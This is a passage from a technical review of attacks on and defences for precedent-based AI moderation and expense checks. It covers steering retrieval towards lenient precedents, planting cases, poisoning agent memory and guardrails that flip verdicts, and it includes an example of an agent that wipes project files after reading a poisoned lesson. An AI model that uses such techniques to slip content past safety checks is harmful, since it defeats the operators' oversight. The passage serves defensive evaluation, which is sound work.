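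CaseLaw has four labels and counts votes for each separately. Suppose 12 of the 16 retrieved cases qualify to vote, and they split into four Safe, three Low-risk, three Mid-risk and two High-risk. The post passes as Safe, although eight of the 12 votes are for a risk label. Pooling the three risk labels before counting would flag the post by eight votes to four. If all 16 cases qualified, five Safe votes could beat 11 risk votes split four, four and three.

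This could happen to an expense checker whose precedents were labelled "pay", "ask for details", "send to compliance" and "refuse". Past reviewers may have agreed that such gifts should not go through automatically but disagreed about what to do instead, which would make the claim more likely to be paid.

This result follows from the published formula, not from a reported attack, and is probably uncommon among ordinary posts. In the stability test, CaseLaw caught 94.9% of unsafe posts, so split votes cleared at most about 5% of them. That figure is weak evidence of how CaseLaw would handle a sender who looks for wording that resembles past cases of differing severity.

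### When a refusal has no vote

CaseLaw's thresholds can also lead to approval, because a retrieved refusal that falls short of its own threshold isn't counted. In this invented example, only the three nearest precedents are close to their thresholds.

| Retrieved case | Verdict | Similarity | Threshold | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a municipal clinic | Refused | 0.91 | 0.93 | No |
| Gift to a state university | Refused | 0.89 | 0.92 | No |
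| Gift to a private clinic | Approved | 0.86 | 0.82 | Yes |

The claim passes by one vote to none, although the two closest cases are refusals. The formula sets no minimum number of votes. If the approval's threshold were 0.90 instead of 0.82, no case would qualify and a human would review the claim. One qualifying approval is enough to prevent that review. This too follows from the published rule, and Lu and colleagues do not report anyone exploiting it.

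The higher thresholds for cases of implicit risk keep them from flagging harmless posts that only look similar. A refused gift to a public hospital is such a case because it differs from a permitted gift by a single word. The refusals that are most important for a steered claim to avoid could therefore be the ones that require the closest match.

Calibration may also limit which posts the approved cases clear. If an approved case cleared many violating posts in the validation set, the share of violations caught would fall, which would be a reason to raise that case's threshold. But a validation set of ordinary posts contains few texts that someone has adjusted until they fall just short of a refusal's threshold.

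Silencing a refusal removes one vote, while replacing it with an approval that votes shifts the margin by two. Starting from *s* refusals and *l* approvals, suppose the sender replaces *r* refusals and silences *q* others. With two labels, the approvals then have a majority when

$$2r+q>s-l$$

If the search retrieves 11 refusals and five approvals, an attacker can give approvals the majority, eight to seven, by replacing three refusals with approvals and keeping one more refusal from counting. Keeping seven refusals from counting also gives approvals the majority, five to four, without adding any new ones.

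### What a vote can guarantee against planted cases

The same arithmetic can give an operator a guarantee. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved how many items an attacker can add, remove or alter before a vote among nearest neighbours could change. If the winning label has *s*ₐ votes and the runner-up has *s*_b, the verdict stays the same as long as the number of poisoned items is at most

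$$\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b+t}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

Here *t* is 1 if a tie goes to the label that is currently winning, and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding up. The proof uses the fact that one poisoned item can corrupt at most one voter. A planted approval pushes out at most one refusal, and deleting a refusal lets in at most one approval.

| Refusals to approvals | Poisoned cases tolerated if a tie means approval | Poisoned cases tolerated if a tie means refusal |
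|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 to 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 to 0 | 7 | 8 |

The first row matches the expense checker that saved its own decisions, where one mistaken approval reversed the verdict. The last row is the limit for any check that retrieves 16 cases, because even a unanimous refusal is not guaranteed to hold against nine planted approvals.

The bound assumes the worst case, and an attacker who can only add cases may need more of them than it suggests. Each new case at the top of the ranking pushes out the case at the bottom. If refusals hold the last four places, four planted approvals are enough to win. If the five existing approvals hold the last five places, the first five planted approvals only replace them, so the count stays at 11 refusals to five approvals and the attacker needs nine planted cases in total.

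Jia and colleagues tested their method on small images, with 5,000 neighbours voting on each one. A vote of that size can have a margin of thousands, so it can tolerate far more poisoning than a vote among 16. A precedent library could not simply use the same number, because the company may have only a few dozen refused gifts to public bodies. In a vote among 5,000 expense claims, approved lunches and taxi fares would far outnumber those refusals.

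Jia and colleagues found that smaller votes were more accurate without an attack but lost their guarantees faster as poisoning increased. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) reports the same trade-off on handwritten digits, where larger votes were more robust and slightly less accurate. CaseLaw's accuracy was still rising at 16 cases, so a moderation library may be able to gain both accuracy and robustness from larger votes, up to a point.

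A better embedding can widen the margin without adding voters. On one image set with 500 poisoned examples, Jia and colleagues improved certified accuracy by 43.0% by switching to features from CLIP, a model pre-trained on a large collection of images and text. Certified accuracy is the share of test items that the method is guaranteed to classify correctly, however the attacker uses the permitted number of changes. For an expense checker, the equivalent would be an embedding that places refused gifts to public hospitals near each other and away from gifts to private hospitals.

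A variant that counts every case within a fixed distance, instead of a fixed number of cases, can sometimes protect a group of verdicts. For example, an attacker with three changes might be able to overturn either of two verdicts but not both. The theorem applies only when the items in a group have different predicted labels, so it gives no extra protection to a series of forbidden claims that should all be refused. One planted approval could count toward approving every claim in the series.

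*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) describes a quick test for operators who suspect that some stored cases are already bad. To test a vote among *k* cases against *n* suspected bad ones, it takes the *k* + *n* nearest cases, deletes *n* that support the winning label, and checks whether that label still wins. Suppose a claim passes by three approvals to two refusals, and the sixth-nearest case is a refusal. Deleting one approval leaves two approvals against three refusals, so the test cannot rule out that a single bad precedent changed the verdict.

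All of these guarantees apply only if the submission stays the same. Rewording it moves its embedding, which can change up to 16 voters at once without any change to the library. A refusal certified against seven planted cases may therefore have no protection if the same gift is described differently.

### A classifier with every label swapped

A language model that reads the precedents can follow them, discount them or ignore them, so the label counts alone no longer determine the verdict. Chen and colleagues measured how closely Class-RAG's classifier follows its library by reversing every label in it, removing the stored explanations and running the system on its familiar test prompts.

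| True label of the prompt | Prompts | Verdicts that changed to match the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 8,142 became "unsafe" (99.49%) |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 1,115 became "safe" (12.29%) |

Examples with strict labels apparently had far more influence than examples with lenient ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3, which they say has memorised unsafe content. Their own fine-tuning on unsafe prompts may also have contributed.

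The paper takes the results as evidence that the classifier follows its examples well. But with the reversed library, the classifier called about 93% of all the prompts unsafe, whatever their true label. The experiment cannot show whether it followed the strict examples or fell back on "unsafe" when the examples contradicted what it had learned.

The 12.29% is the relevant number for an attacker, and it is lower than one might fear. Because of the fixed quota, each unsafe prompt came with the two nearest examples labelled safe, which were really unsafe prompts that resembled it, and two examples labelled unsafe, which were really harmless. Even with close lenient precedents and no genuine strict one, the classifier still classified about seven in eight unsafe prompts as unsafe.

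Models may not show the same resistance elsewhere, for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues removed all explanations, but a planted precedent could include a persuasive one. Second, Llama 3's safety training covers things like violence and sexual content. It would not make a gift basket for a hospital manager look dangerous, so a model judging expense claims would have to rely on the company's rules and precedents.

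Most of the benefit of adding examples seems to come from the first few. Chen and colleagues varied the number of examples in the input, keeping safe and unsafe ones equal in number, and averaged the AUPRC on I2P++ over edited and unedited prompts. The score was 0.303 with no examples, 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight. The first pair accounts for almost four fifths of the total gain. If so few precedents can correct a verdict, one or two misleading ones may be enough to damage it, though Chen and colleagues did not test that.

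### Models that copy the label of a similar example

A language model may simply repeat the label of the example that looks most like the new item. *Z-ICL* (2022) called this the copying effect. In its main test, one example was identical to the item the models had to classify, and that example's label was either right or wrong. The models copied the label in most cases. A steered claim would create a similar situation, because the retrieved approval would look almost identical to the claim.

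*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, also from 2022, found contrary evidence. Models kept up to 95% of the benefit of examples when they saw only the inputs or only the set of possible labels, in the right format. Much of the benefit came from learning what the inputs and labels look like, not which label belongs to which input. This suggests that a wrong label on a precedent might do little harm.

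The two findings are compatible if labels matter mainly when an example closely resembles the new item, which is when a similarity search would select it. The second paper also suggests that examples may not help with a task if the model hasn't already learned how its inputs relate to its labels. This is a concern for company rules. Models learn in training that "wonderful" belongs in a positive review, but they are less likely to have learned that this company treats the staff of state-run bodies as public officials. A model that failed to learn this from the precedents would be guessing, even without an attacker.

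Models copy an example's label more reliably when the example is repeated. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) placed exact copies of the test item among the examples in a task that classified film-review sentences as positive or negative. One copy improved the results even with flipped labels, but the models did not always follow it. With four copies, they always gave the copies' label, whether or not it was flipped.

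Near-duplicates can therefore have undue influence even when the verdict isn't decided by a vote among precedents. A model that reads four approvals of the same monthly gift basket may treat their agreement as confirmation, although all four stem from one decision. The experiment used exact copies and a simple task, so it does not show how a current model would treat similar but distinct expense claims.

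Training also affects this tendency. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with random, similar or contrasting examples in their inputs. The model trained on similar examples did more blind copying, repeating a label from the input whether or not its example resembled the new item, and made less use of the knowledge stored in its weights. This was a stress test, not a forecast of behaviour in use, but it is a reason for caution because an operator who trains a judge on the nearest precedents for each case would create much the same conditions.

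### Harmless text that changes a guardrail's verdict

Retrieved text can change a verdict even if it contains no labels and has no bearing on the decision. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in guardrail models, separate models that label an AI system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The study tested three versions of Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned for this job, and two general models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, with the same kind of instructions.

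The study used 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. For each query, a word-matching search picked five passages from almost 28 million in English Wikipedia. Each guardrail judged the query once alone and once with the passages. In a second experiment, the guardrails judged 54,179 responses that eight language models had written to these queries. Between judgments of the same response, only the passages shown alongside the query changed.

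The main measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the retrieved context changes. For a guardrail *g* and *N* queries, where *x*⁺ is query *x* with its passages, it is

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\big|\{x:\;g(x)\neq g(x^{+})\}\big|}{N}$$

| | Judging queries | Judging responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
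| Flips from a right verdict to a wrong one | 72% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |

All the queries in the first column were harmful, so a change from right to wrong there means that a guardrail let through a query it had previously caught. On average, the share of harmful queries that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Given the average flip rate, this means that about 9% of the queries went from caught to missed and about 2% went the other way. The 72% in the table is lower than the share calculated from these figures because it averages the five guardrails' own percentages, counting each equally however many verdicts it changed. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, changed the most verdicts, on 24% of the queries, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse.

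The second column needs careful reading because a wrong verdict on a response can be too strict or too lenient. She and colleagues checked 200 flips by hand, including 50 for responses to harmless queries, and 46.5% of the 200 went from safe to unsafe. The guardrails also differed widely. For responses to harmful queries, a third of Llama Guard 3's checked flips were for the worse, compared with 80% of Llama Guard 4's. These two percentages are rough because each is based on 30 flips.

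A guardrail's stability rank in judging queries did not predict its rank in judging responses. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable on queries and the least stable on responses. The number of flips also depended on which model wrote the response. Responses from Gemma-7B produced the fewest flips in two of the guardrails and the most in GPT-oss-20B.

#### Which features of the passages mattered

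One passage caused many flips, and further passages added few. When GPT-oss-20B judged responses, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. For some guardrails, though, more passages changed the direction of the flips. The share of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful queries that were for the worse rose from 55.1% with one passage to 94.7% with ten.

The relevance of the retrieved passages had a modest effect on how often verdicts flipped, and the effect varied by model. When She et al. replaced the passages with random ones from the same collection, the flip rate for responses fell by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in four of the five guardrails. The flip rate for queries fell in three guardrails but rose in the other two, most clearly in Llama Guard 4. Switching from word matching to an embedding search lowered most of the flip rates, but verdicts still flipped. Two general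 remedies helped only a little.

She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous. Adding passages changed about 14% of the guardrails' verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The passages had made the guardrails more lenient in general, so they raised fewer false alarms on harmless queries but missed more harmful ones. She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a more complicated input leaves them uncertain.

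Class-RAG's classifier leaned the opposite way when its retrieved examples contradicted its training. The two results do not conflict, because the experiments differ in almost everything, including the models, the training and the kind of text retrieved. But nobody can assume that a model will err on the side of caution when precedents contradict what it learned.

#### From encyclopaedia text to precedents

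The results mean that adding retrieved text to a model's input can itself change the verdict of a precedent-based check. An operator who adds a library of precedents to a working guardrail could make it miss things it used to catch, even if every stored case is correct and nobody attacks the library. A test of lenient precedents also needs a comparison with unrelated text of similar length, because otherwise a tester might blame the precedents for changed verdicts that any added text would have caused.

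The study does not measure the effect of lenient precedents, because its passages carried no verdicts and were not chosen to favour approval. The research on copying suggests that a labelled approval of a nearly identical request might have a much stronger effect, though the effect might be weaker in a model trained to compare cases carefully. The small effect of relevance is also no evidence that similar precedents are harmless, because a relevant encyclopaedia passage is about the same subject as the request but does not recommend a decision.

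A changed verdict also means something different in a precedent-based check. She et al. wanted guardrails to ignore the retrieved passages, so they counted every change as a failure of robustness. But a precedent-based check is supposed to change its verdict when it retrieves a relevant case. For example, retrieving a past refusal of a gift to a public clinic should turn a mistaken approval into a refusal. A suitable test would keep a forbidden claim fixed, replace its strict precedents with lenient ones, and count only changes from refusal to approval.

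## Defences at the retrieval stage

A misleading precedent can affect a verdict only if it reaches the vote or the model, so an operator can try to block it during retrieval. Most available defences come from systems built for accuracy. A limited literature search found no tests of them against a sender who knew the defence and worded submissions to evade it, so the countermoves described here are mostly inferred from how each defence works.

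### Reserving places for refusals

Class-RAG's fixed quota guarantees the model two refusals, and approvals cannot compete for their places.

Suppose the public-hospital claim has similarities between 0.93 and 0.96 to four approved gifts to private clinics, 0.91 to a refused gift to a public clinic, and 0.55 to two refused minibar bills. An ordinary search for four cases returns only the approvals. With the quota, the search returns the refused gift however close the approvals are. To push it out, the sender would have to make the claim more similar to both minibar bills than to the refused gift, which is hard to do while still claiming for a gift.

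The sender's task is easier if the library also holds gifts that the company refused for other reasons, such as a missing receipt or an excessive price. The sender can word the claim to resemble those refusals, which fill both places even though they plainly do not apply to a claim with a receipt and a modest price. The model might then approve the claim. The operator could reserve a place for each ground of refusal, but someone would first have to record the ground for every stored case.

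The quota lengthens the model's input. On the Unsafe Diffusion prompts, Class-RAG's average AUPRC rose from 0.932 with no examples to 0.974 with four and 0.980 with eight. Chen and colleagues note that the gains level off at about eight examples and that longer inputs require more computing than a larger library does. They used equal numbers of examples with each label in all these runs, so the results do not show how much the quota improves on an ordinary search for the same number of cases. The quota is also useless for a simple vote, because two approvals and two refusals always tie.

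### Searching on the facts that decide the case

Searching on extracted facts reduces the risk that harmless detail hides a decisive one, and in CaseLaw it more than halved the number of missed unsafe posts. However, the operator has to annotate posts to train an extractor and run every stored case through it.

NoteCap's instructions describe the content in general terms and contain no policy, so Lu and colleagues can leave the extractor alone when the policy changes. The drawback is that a new rule may depend on a fact that no field records. An expense checker would need a field for the recipient's status, and the search could then lower the score of any precedent whose status differs from the claim's:

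$$s'(w,p)=s(w,p)-\beta\,m(w,p)$$

Here *m* is 1 if the field differs and 0 if it matches, and β is the size of the penalty. In the toy example with three numbers per embedding, the approved gift to a private clinic scored 0.98 and the refused dinner for a ministry official scored 0.68. The refusal ranks first once β exceeds 0.30.

A sender who knows this will target the extractor. NoteCap keeps only a few suspicious passages, so a post full of passages that look riskier than they are might crowd out the one that is truly risky. On an expense claim, an ambiguous name such as "university hospital" might lead the extractor to record a private recipient. The operator can reduce this risk by letting the extractor record "unknown" and sending those claims to a person. Lu and colleagues compared the accuracy and stability of extractors but did not test them under attack.

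### Filtering before ranking

Storing a policy version number with each case lets the software filter out precedents that predate the current policy, which similarity scores can't identify. The filter must run before the search ranks the cases. Otherwise, if the search retrieves 16 cases and 14 are outdated, the software decides the claim from only two precedents, even if the database holds enough valid ones to fill all 16 places.

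A strict version filter excludes much of the library after every policy change. CaseLaw's lower accuracy with smaller libraries suggests how much accuracy an operator could lose while staff recheck old decisions. A finer filter would record which rule each decision relied on and exclude only the cases that the change affects. Lu and colleagues keep the old cases and have moderators correct their labels, with a versioned record of each revision and the cases it affected. Neither filtering nor relabelling helps against an approval that is recent and correct but concerns a different kind of recipient.

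Filtering by authority means counting only certain people's decisions as precedents, or giving those decisions more weight. Tran and colleagues describe a general method of this kind, RAGRank, which adds a source's authority to its retrieval score. In the expense checker, letting only compliance staff create precedents would break the loop in which one mistaken approval supports the next. It would also give those staff more work and give attackers a reason to deceive one of them or take over one of their accounts.

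The operator could also filter cases by origin. Never letting a person's past claims support their next one would stop employees from using their own truthful claims as precedents for later ones, but two colleagues working together could still file precedents for each other. A limited search found no experiment that measures how well filters on version, authority or origin work in a precedent-based check.

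### Duplicates and balance

The operator can group near-identical cases and count each group once, so that one repeated decision doesn't outweigh the rest. But two claims that differ only in the words "private" and "public" have nearly identical embeddings, so a clean-up tool that keeps one case from each pair could delete the only relevant refusal.

Class-RAG's library avoids this danger because Chen and colleagues grouped safe and unsafe examples separately. For each concept in their training data, they formed seven clusters of safe prompts and seven of unsafe ones, then kept the most central prompt from each. This reduced 61,128 prompts to 7,050 and kept the labels roughly equal within each concept. Balancing the labels only across the whole library would be less useful, because a topic could still have only approvals.

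The method favours typical cases, but a check often needs the unusual ones near the boundary. When Chen and colleagues built an additional library from two other collections, they formed 1,000 clusters for each label and dropped every cluster with only one example, which removed nine safe clusters and 300 unsafe ones. An expense library built the same way would drop the company's only example of a refused gift to a state-run museum.

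Balancing the labels can also cause false alarms. CaseLaw did best with equal numbers of each label, but the posts it judged were probably balanced too. In the stability test, NoteCap's version labelled 89% of safe posts as safe, and 85.3% of the posts it labelled safe were safe. About 15 unsafe posts therefore passed for every 100 safe posts in the test. Those 15 were 5.1% of all unsafe posts, so the test had about 300 unsafe posts for every 100 safe ones.

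Few companies receive claims in that proportion. If 100 claims in 10,000 broke the policy, the same error rates would give about 95 correct flags and 1,090 wrongful ones. An operator who balances the library should therefore test it on the ordinary mix of claims. An attacker who can add cases could get around a limit on duplicates by varying the wording enough that each case counts as distinct.

### Thresholds and deeper votes

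CaseLaw's separate threshold for each case keeps distant precedents from affecting the decision when the library holds nothing relevant, but setting 40,000 thresholds well takes a lot of data. Lu and colleagues calibrated them on 5,000 validation posts. Retrieving 16 cases per post produced 80,000 results, so each stored case appeared only twice on average. Many thresholds may therefore be based on very few close matches.

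An operator could include reworded versions of refused claims in the validation set. This would make it harder for senders to keep refusals just below their thresholds, but it could also flag more legitimate claims.

Retrieving more cases reduces the influence of each one. Lu and colleagues varied the number of cases that vote from 4 to 24 and changed nothing else.

| Cases retrieved | Safe posts: precision / recall | Unsafe posts: precision / recall | Unsafe posts passed as safe (calculated) |
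|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% / 76% | 72% / 73% | 7.6% |
| 16 | 85% / 88% | 85% / 82% | 5.2% |
| 24 | 87% / 87% | 85% / 84% | 4.3% |

The last column is calculated from the figures for safe posts, assuming three unsafe posts for every safe one. Its values are much lower than the published recall for unsafe posts would lead one to expect. The published figures probably count a post as missed if it received the wrong risk level, since they are close to the averages over the three risk levels in CaseLaw's main test. For a policy check, labelling a high-risk post medium-risk is a much smaller failure than labelling it safe.

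Beyond 16 cases, none of the published figures changed by more than two percentage points, which Lu and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. The share of wrongly passed posts still fell by about a sixth, though this is approximate because it was calculated from rounded percentages.

Voting among more retrieved cases can make the check less reliable on rare topics. Suppose the company has six relevant refusals and hundreds of approved client gifts that meet their thresholds. The refusals can form a majority of the *k* cases that vote only if *k* is less than 12. With 16 cases, approvals outnumber refusals by at least ten to six, even if all six refusals rank at the top and the sender has done nothing to hide them. The best number of cases therefore depends on how many relevant refusals the library holds for the topic. Where it holds enough, a larger vote forces a sender to displace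 more of them, though a single rewording may still do so.

### Deciding what may become a precedent

Twenty senior moderators labelled CaseLaw's first cases in five rounds. In each round, a second moderator judged a random 10% of the cases without seeing the first label, and Lu and colleagues accepted the batch only if the two agreed on more than 95% of these. High agreement shows that moderators apply a policy consistently, but they could still share a misunderstanding of it.

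Cases that arrive later stay out of the search until their batch passes its audit, but a batch can meet an overall target despite a cluster of errors on rare claims. The operator could fix this by applying the target to each type of claim separately. The 20 mistaken hospital gifts in the earlier example would then form their own group, with an agreement of 0%, and stay out of the search. Small groups need much fuller review, which means more work for human auditors.

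Careful review still would not stop an employee who first seeds the library with truthful claims, because each of those approvals is correct. One remedy is to store a refused counterpart with every approval that is close to a ban. For example, the library would store an approved gift to a private clinic alongside the same claim for a public clinic, marked as refused. The two texts are almost identical, so wording that retrieves one will usually retrieve the other. CoPro, the collection on which Chen and colleagues trained Class-RAG, pairs prompts in a similar way, but nobody has tested such pairs as a defence against steering. Legitimate claims would also retrieve both precedents, so the check would need a model that can tell the two apart.

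### A detector with a perfect score

CLD-KB is designed to detect any planted items already in a library from their embeddings. Solanki and colleagues built it to counter their own attack on the simulated checkpoint, in which each planted rule mixes vocabulary from all three categories of genuine rules (workflow, rules of engagement and capability).

The first of its two detectors is a one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around normal examples without needing any bad ones. It flags rules outside that boundary. The second detector measures how evenly a rule lies between the categories. For each category *c*, it finds the closest stored rule and takes the distance *d*, which is one minus the cosine similarity. It then calculates

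$$\text{spread}(r)=\max_c d_c(r)-\min_c d_c(r)$$

An ordinary rule is close to its own category and far from at least one other, so its spread is large. A rule that draws equally on all three categories has a small spread. In the test, every genuine rule had a spread above 0.20 and every planted rule had one below 0.15. Solanki and colleagues set the threshold at 0.17.

CLD-KB rejects a rule if either detector flags it. It works through the ten rules nearest to a command, gives the model the first three that pass, and permanently deletes any it rejects. This adds about 7 milliseconds per mission. If more than seven of the ten rules were planted, fewer than three genuine rules would remain for the model.

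Solanki and colleagues report that CLD-KB caught all 24 planted rules and wrongly flagged none of the 60 genuine ones. Two standard anomaly detectors, DBSCAN and LOF, caught none of the planted rules, while K-means clustering and Isolation Forest caught 13 each.

This result is weaker than it looks because Solanki and colleagues set the spread threshold in a gap between the same rules they then tested it on, which guaranteed the clean separation. They also counted false alarms on the same 60 rules they had used to fit the detectors.

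The reported benefit of combining the detectors doesn't make sense either. On its own, the one-class detector caught all 24 planted rules and raised one false alarm. The combination flags anything that either detector flags, so at the same setting it would have raised that false alarm too, and there were no more planted rules to catch. The drop to zero false alarms must therefore come from a different setting or an inconsistency in the results. Elsewhere in the paper, Solanki and colleagues credit the first detector with zero false alarms.

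The published formulas raise a more serious doubt, because the second detector compares a rule with all stored rules in each category, and for a genuine rule that includes the rule itself. Its distance to its own category is therefore zero. Suppose the nearest other rule in its category is 0.12 away and the farthest category is 0.25 away. The formula gives a spread of 0.25, well above the threshold. If the same rule were new to the library, its spread would be 0.13 and CLD-KB would delete it.

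The one-class detector has a similar problem. It measures the likeness of two rules as

$$e^{-0.1\,d^2}$$

where *d* is now the straight-line distance between their standardised embeddings. With 768 numbers per embedding, the typical squared distance between two genuine rules is about 1,500, which makes their likeness practically zero. The boundary would then consist of 60 tiny regions, one around each known rule, with almost any new text outside.

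If the software follows these formulas, CLD-KB behaves much like a list of approved rules. It would flag nearly every addition, including legitimate ones, and a plain list would do the same job more simply. A fair test would fit the detectors on some genuine rules and count false alarms on other genuine rules. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that a changing library may need retraining.

The researchers ran no attack designed to avoid CLD-KB, and they leave planted rules that imitate a single category to future work. The second detector would have little to detect if an attacker wrote a false permission in the ordinary vocabulary of one category. In an expense library, for example, a planted gift approval would naturally read like any other gift approval. Neither detector can catch a sender who steers the search towards genuine approvals, because that attack plants nothing in the library.

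### When the honest precedent is the outlier

General defences against poisoning often flag documents that conflict with the rest. GRADA, which Tran and colleagues also describe, builds a graph of the similarities between retrieved documents and ranks poorly connected ones lower. This can remove a planted text that contradicts several genuine ones.

In a precedent search, a consistency filter might discard the only case that shows why the claim is forbidden. If steering brings up 15 approvals and one refusal, the refusal is the odd one out. Planted texts can also avoid standing out. The two-passage attack described earlier usually succeeded despite a filter that looks for unusual attention patterns. A limited search found no reported results for GRADA or RAGRank against an attacker who had adapted to them.

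### Scoring a precedent against the new case

Some precedents are harmless for one claim and misleading for another, so examining the library alone can't identify them. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores each stored item together with the current task when the item is retrieved. The system protects AI agents that turn past work into reusable lessons.

In one example, an agent reads a misleading note that routine cleanup means emptying the whole workspace, and turns it into a lesson. A later user asks the agent to delete only temporary files. With the lesson in its input, the agent deletes project files as well.

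To train the scoring model, Chen and colleagues run the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the original lesson and once with a neutral version. They label the lesson an attack risk if an attack succeeds only with the original, and a task risk if the agent completes the user's task only with the neutral version. The model learns to predict both risks from the lesson's text, the current task and a graph of the actions and files the lesson came from. In use, ExpGuard sends any lesson that scores high on either risk to a language model for rewriting, then scores it again. It withholds the lesson if several rewrites fail to lower the risk.

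When allowed to flag 10% of harmless items, ExpGuard found 69% to 76% of the risky ones across three benchmarks and three agents. Roughly 7% to 16% of all items were risky, so between a third and three fifths of the flagged items would have been risky. One benchmark, MemForm, contains authentic but misleading experiences that resemble a correct approval for a private hospital.

A further test measured how often attacks on the agents succeeded in three environments. A-MemGuard, a general memory defence, checks a memory against related ones and stores lessons from past errors.

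| Attack | No defence | A-MemGuard | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement of a lesson | 44.6–62.3% | 19.8–24.7% | 10.9–15.4% |
| MemoryGraft | 49.7–67.9% | 10.9–20.4% | 8.8–16.8% |
| Sleeper Memory Poisoning, which takes effect in a later task | 52.7–71.6% | 17.2–29.1% | 14.4–26.5% |

Agents also completed more legitimate tasks with ExpGuard than with any other defence in the comparison. Chen and colleagues call the last two attacks "adapted", but this appears to mean that they were fitted to the test environments, not tuned to defeat ExpGuard. A determined attacker could therefore succeed more often than these attacks did against ExpGuard.

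An attacker would have some room to adapt to ExpGuard, because its score depends partly on the current task, which the sender writes in a policy check. A stored item's history is harder to forge, but it accounts for only some of ExpGuard's accuracy. On MemForm, with GPT-6 Luna as the agent, a simpler model that read only the text had an AUPRC of 0.607. ExpGuard reached 0.665 with the links in the history scrambled and 0.714 with them intact.

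The protection added an average of 9.7 seconds and about 1,600 tokens per task, which would be easier for an expense checker to accept than for a platform screening live posts. It also has to let enough useful material through. At the strictest setting no attack succeeded, but agents completed only 11% to 13% of their tasks because no lesson reached them. A rewritten precedent no longer records what the company decided, so an operator would have to keep the original for audits.

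### What a record of retrieval can reveal

Defenders can also look for attacks by monitoring what an agent does with its memory. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) studied a detector that searches the log of an agent's tool calls for a retrieval from memory followed by an outgoing message or shared document. When the agent could get the attacker's data only through a logged retrieval, the pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks.

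The pattern disappears if the surrounding software puts the memory into the agent's input without a logged call. Leong rebuilt the MINJA attack with and without logged retrieval. The pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks with it and in none of the 141 without it, though these came from only a few distinct scenarios. Most precedent-based checks would lack a logged call, because the software runs the search before the model sees the claim. The operator can fix this particular gap by logging the search.

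Even a complete log doesn't separate attacks from normal work. Across 13 models, the detector flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If one session in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be correct, or about 25 false alarms for each real one. When the detector also checked the recipient's address, it still flagged 45% of legitimate external business emails. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter but has since withdrawn that advice. The pattern would be even less informative in a precedent-based check, where a search precedes every verdict.

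A log of which precedents supported each approval is more useful for repairing the precedent library than for preventing bad payments. If the expense checker keeps one, staff who discover a mistaken payment can find the later approvals that relied on it and remove them from the library together, but the company will already have paid those claims.

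## Defences at the policy-check stage

If the retrieval defences fail, the four cases that reach the checker with the public-hospital claim may all be approved gifts to private clinics. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes two retrieval-stage defences but concedes that they may fail when the misleading document is itself retrievable, and recommends a defence at the point where the model produces its answer. One of its examples is a legal system in which someone makes a document with an incorrect judgment retrievable. The expense checker has a harder problem, because the four approvals are accurate records that do not apply to this claim.

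Most of the evidence on defences at the policy check comes from work on question answering, general moderation and filters for harmful requests. A limited literature search found no test of these defences against a sender who had steered retrieval towards lenient precedents.

### Basing the verdict on the written rule

The operator can give the model the gift rule with every claim, taken from a fixed source that the search cannot affect, and instruct it that precedents may illustrate the rule but not override it. The rule treats public hospital staff as officials, and the claim names a public hospital, so the model should refuse the claim. The four approvals can still help with a smaller question, such as whether a fruit basket counts as a gift.

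This defence works better for clear rules than for vague ones. If the state owns 40% of a hospital and the policy doesn't define "state-run", whether the hospital qualifies will in effect depend on the precedents, and a sender can choose words that retrieve favourable ones.

The model also has to follow the rule, which is harder when the rule departs from what the model learned in training. *GMP* (Dong, She et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,000 texts under four short rule sets, each of which listed what was forbidden and allowed everything else. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 with the rules for shopping reviews but only 0.51 with those for a live esports chat, which tolerate many insults. About half of the violations it reported in the chat were not violations. The models seemed to react to offensive words even where the rules allowed them. A gift ban is the reverse case, since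 it forbids something that looks harmless. A model that relied on its training rather than the rule might approve the gift, but *GMP* did not test this.

### How far instructions and extra reasoning go

An instruction about precedents is easy to add, and She et al. tested a similar one. They told five guardrail models to ignore any retrieved documents in the input. The flip rate fell in three of the five models when they judged queries and in all five when they judged responses. The reductions were small, and in four models a larger share of the remaining flips on queries went from a right verdict to a wrong one.

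More reasoning also helped only slightly. With high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B's flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on responses. Fewer of its flips on queries were for the worse, but it still missed more harmful queries with retrieved passages than without them. GPT-oss-20B used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so She and colleagues left it out.

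In GMP's test of changing rules, reasoning raised DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. With reasoning, DeepSeek's average response time across both of the benchmark's tasks rose from about 10 seconds to 70.

An expense checker would need a subtler instruction than the one She and colleagues tried, because a model that ignored everything retrieved could not use precedents.

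### Comparing the decisive facts

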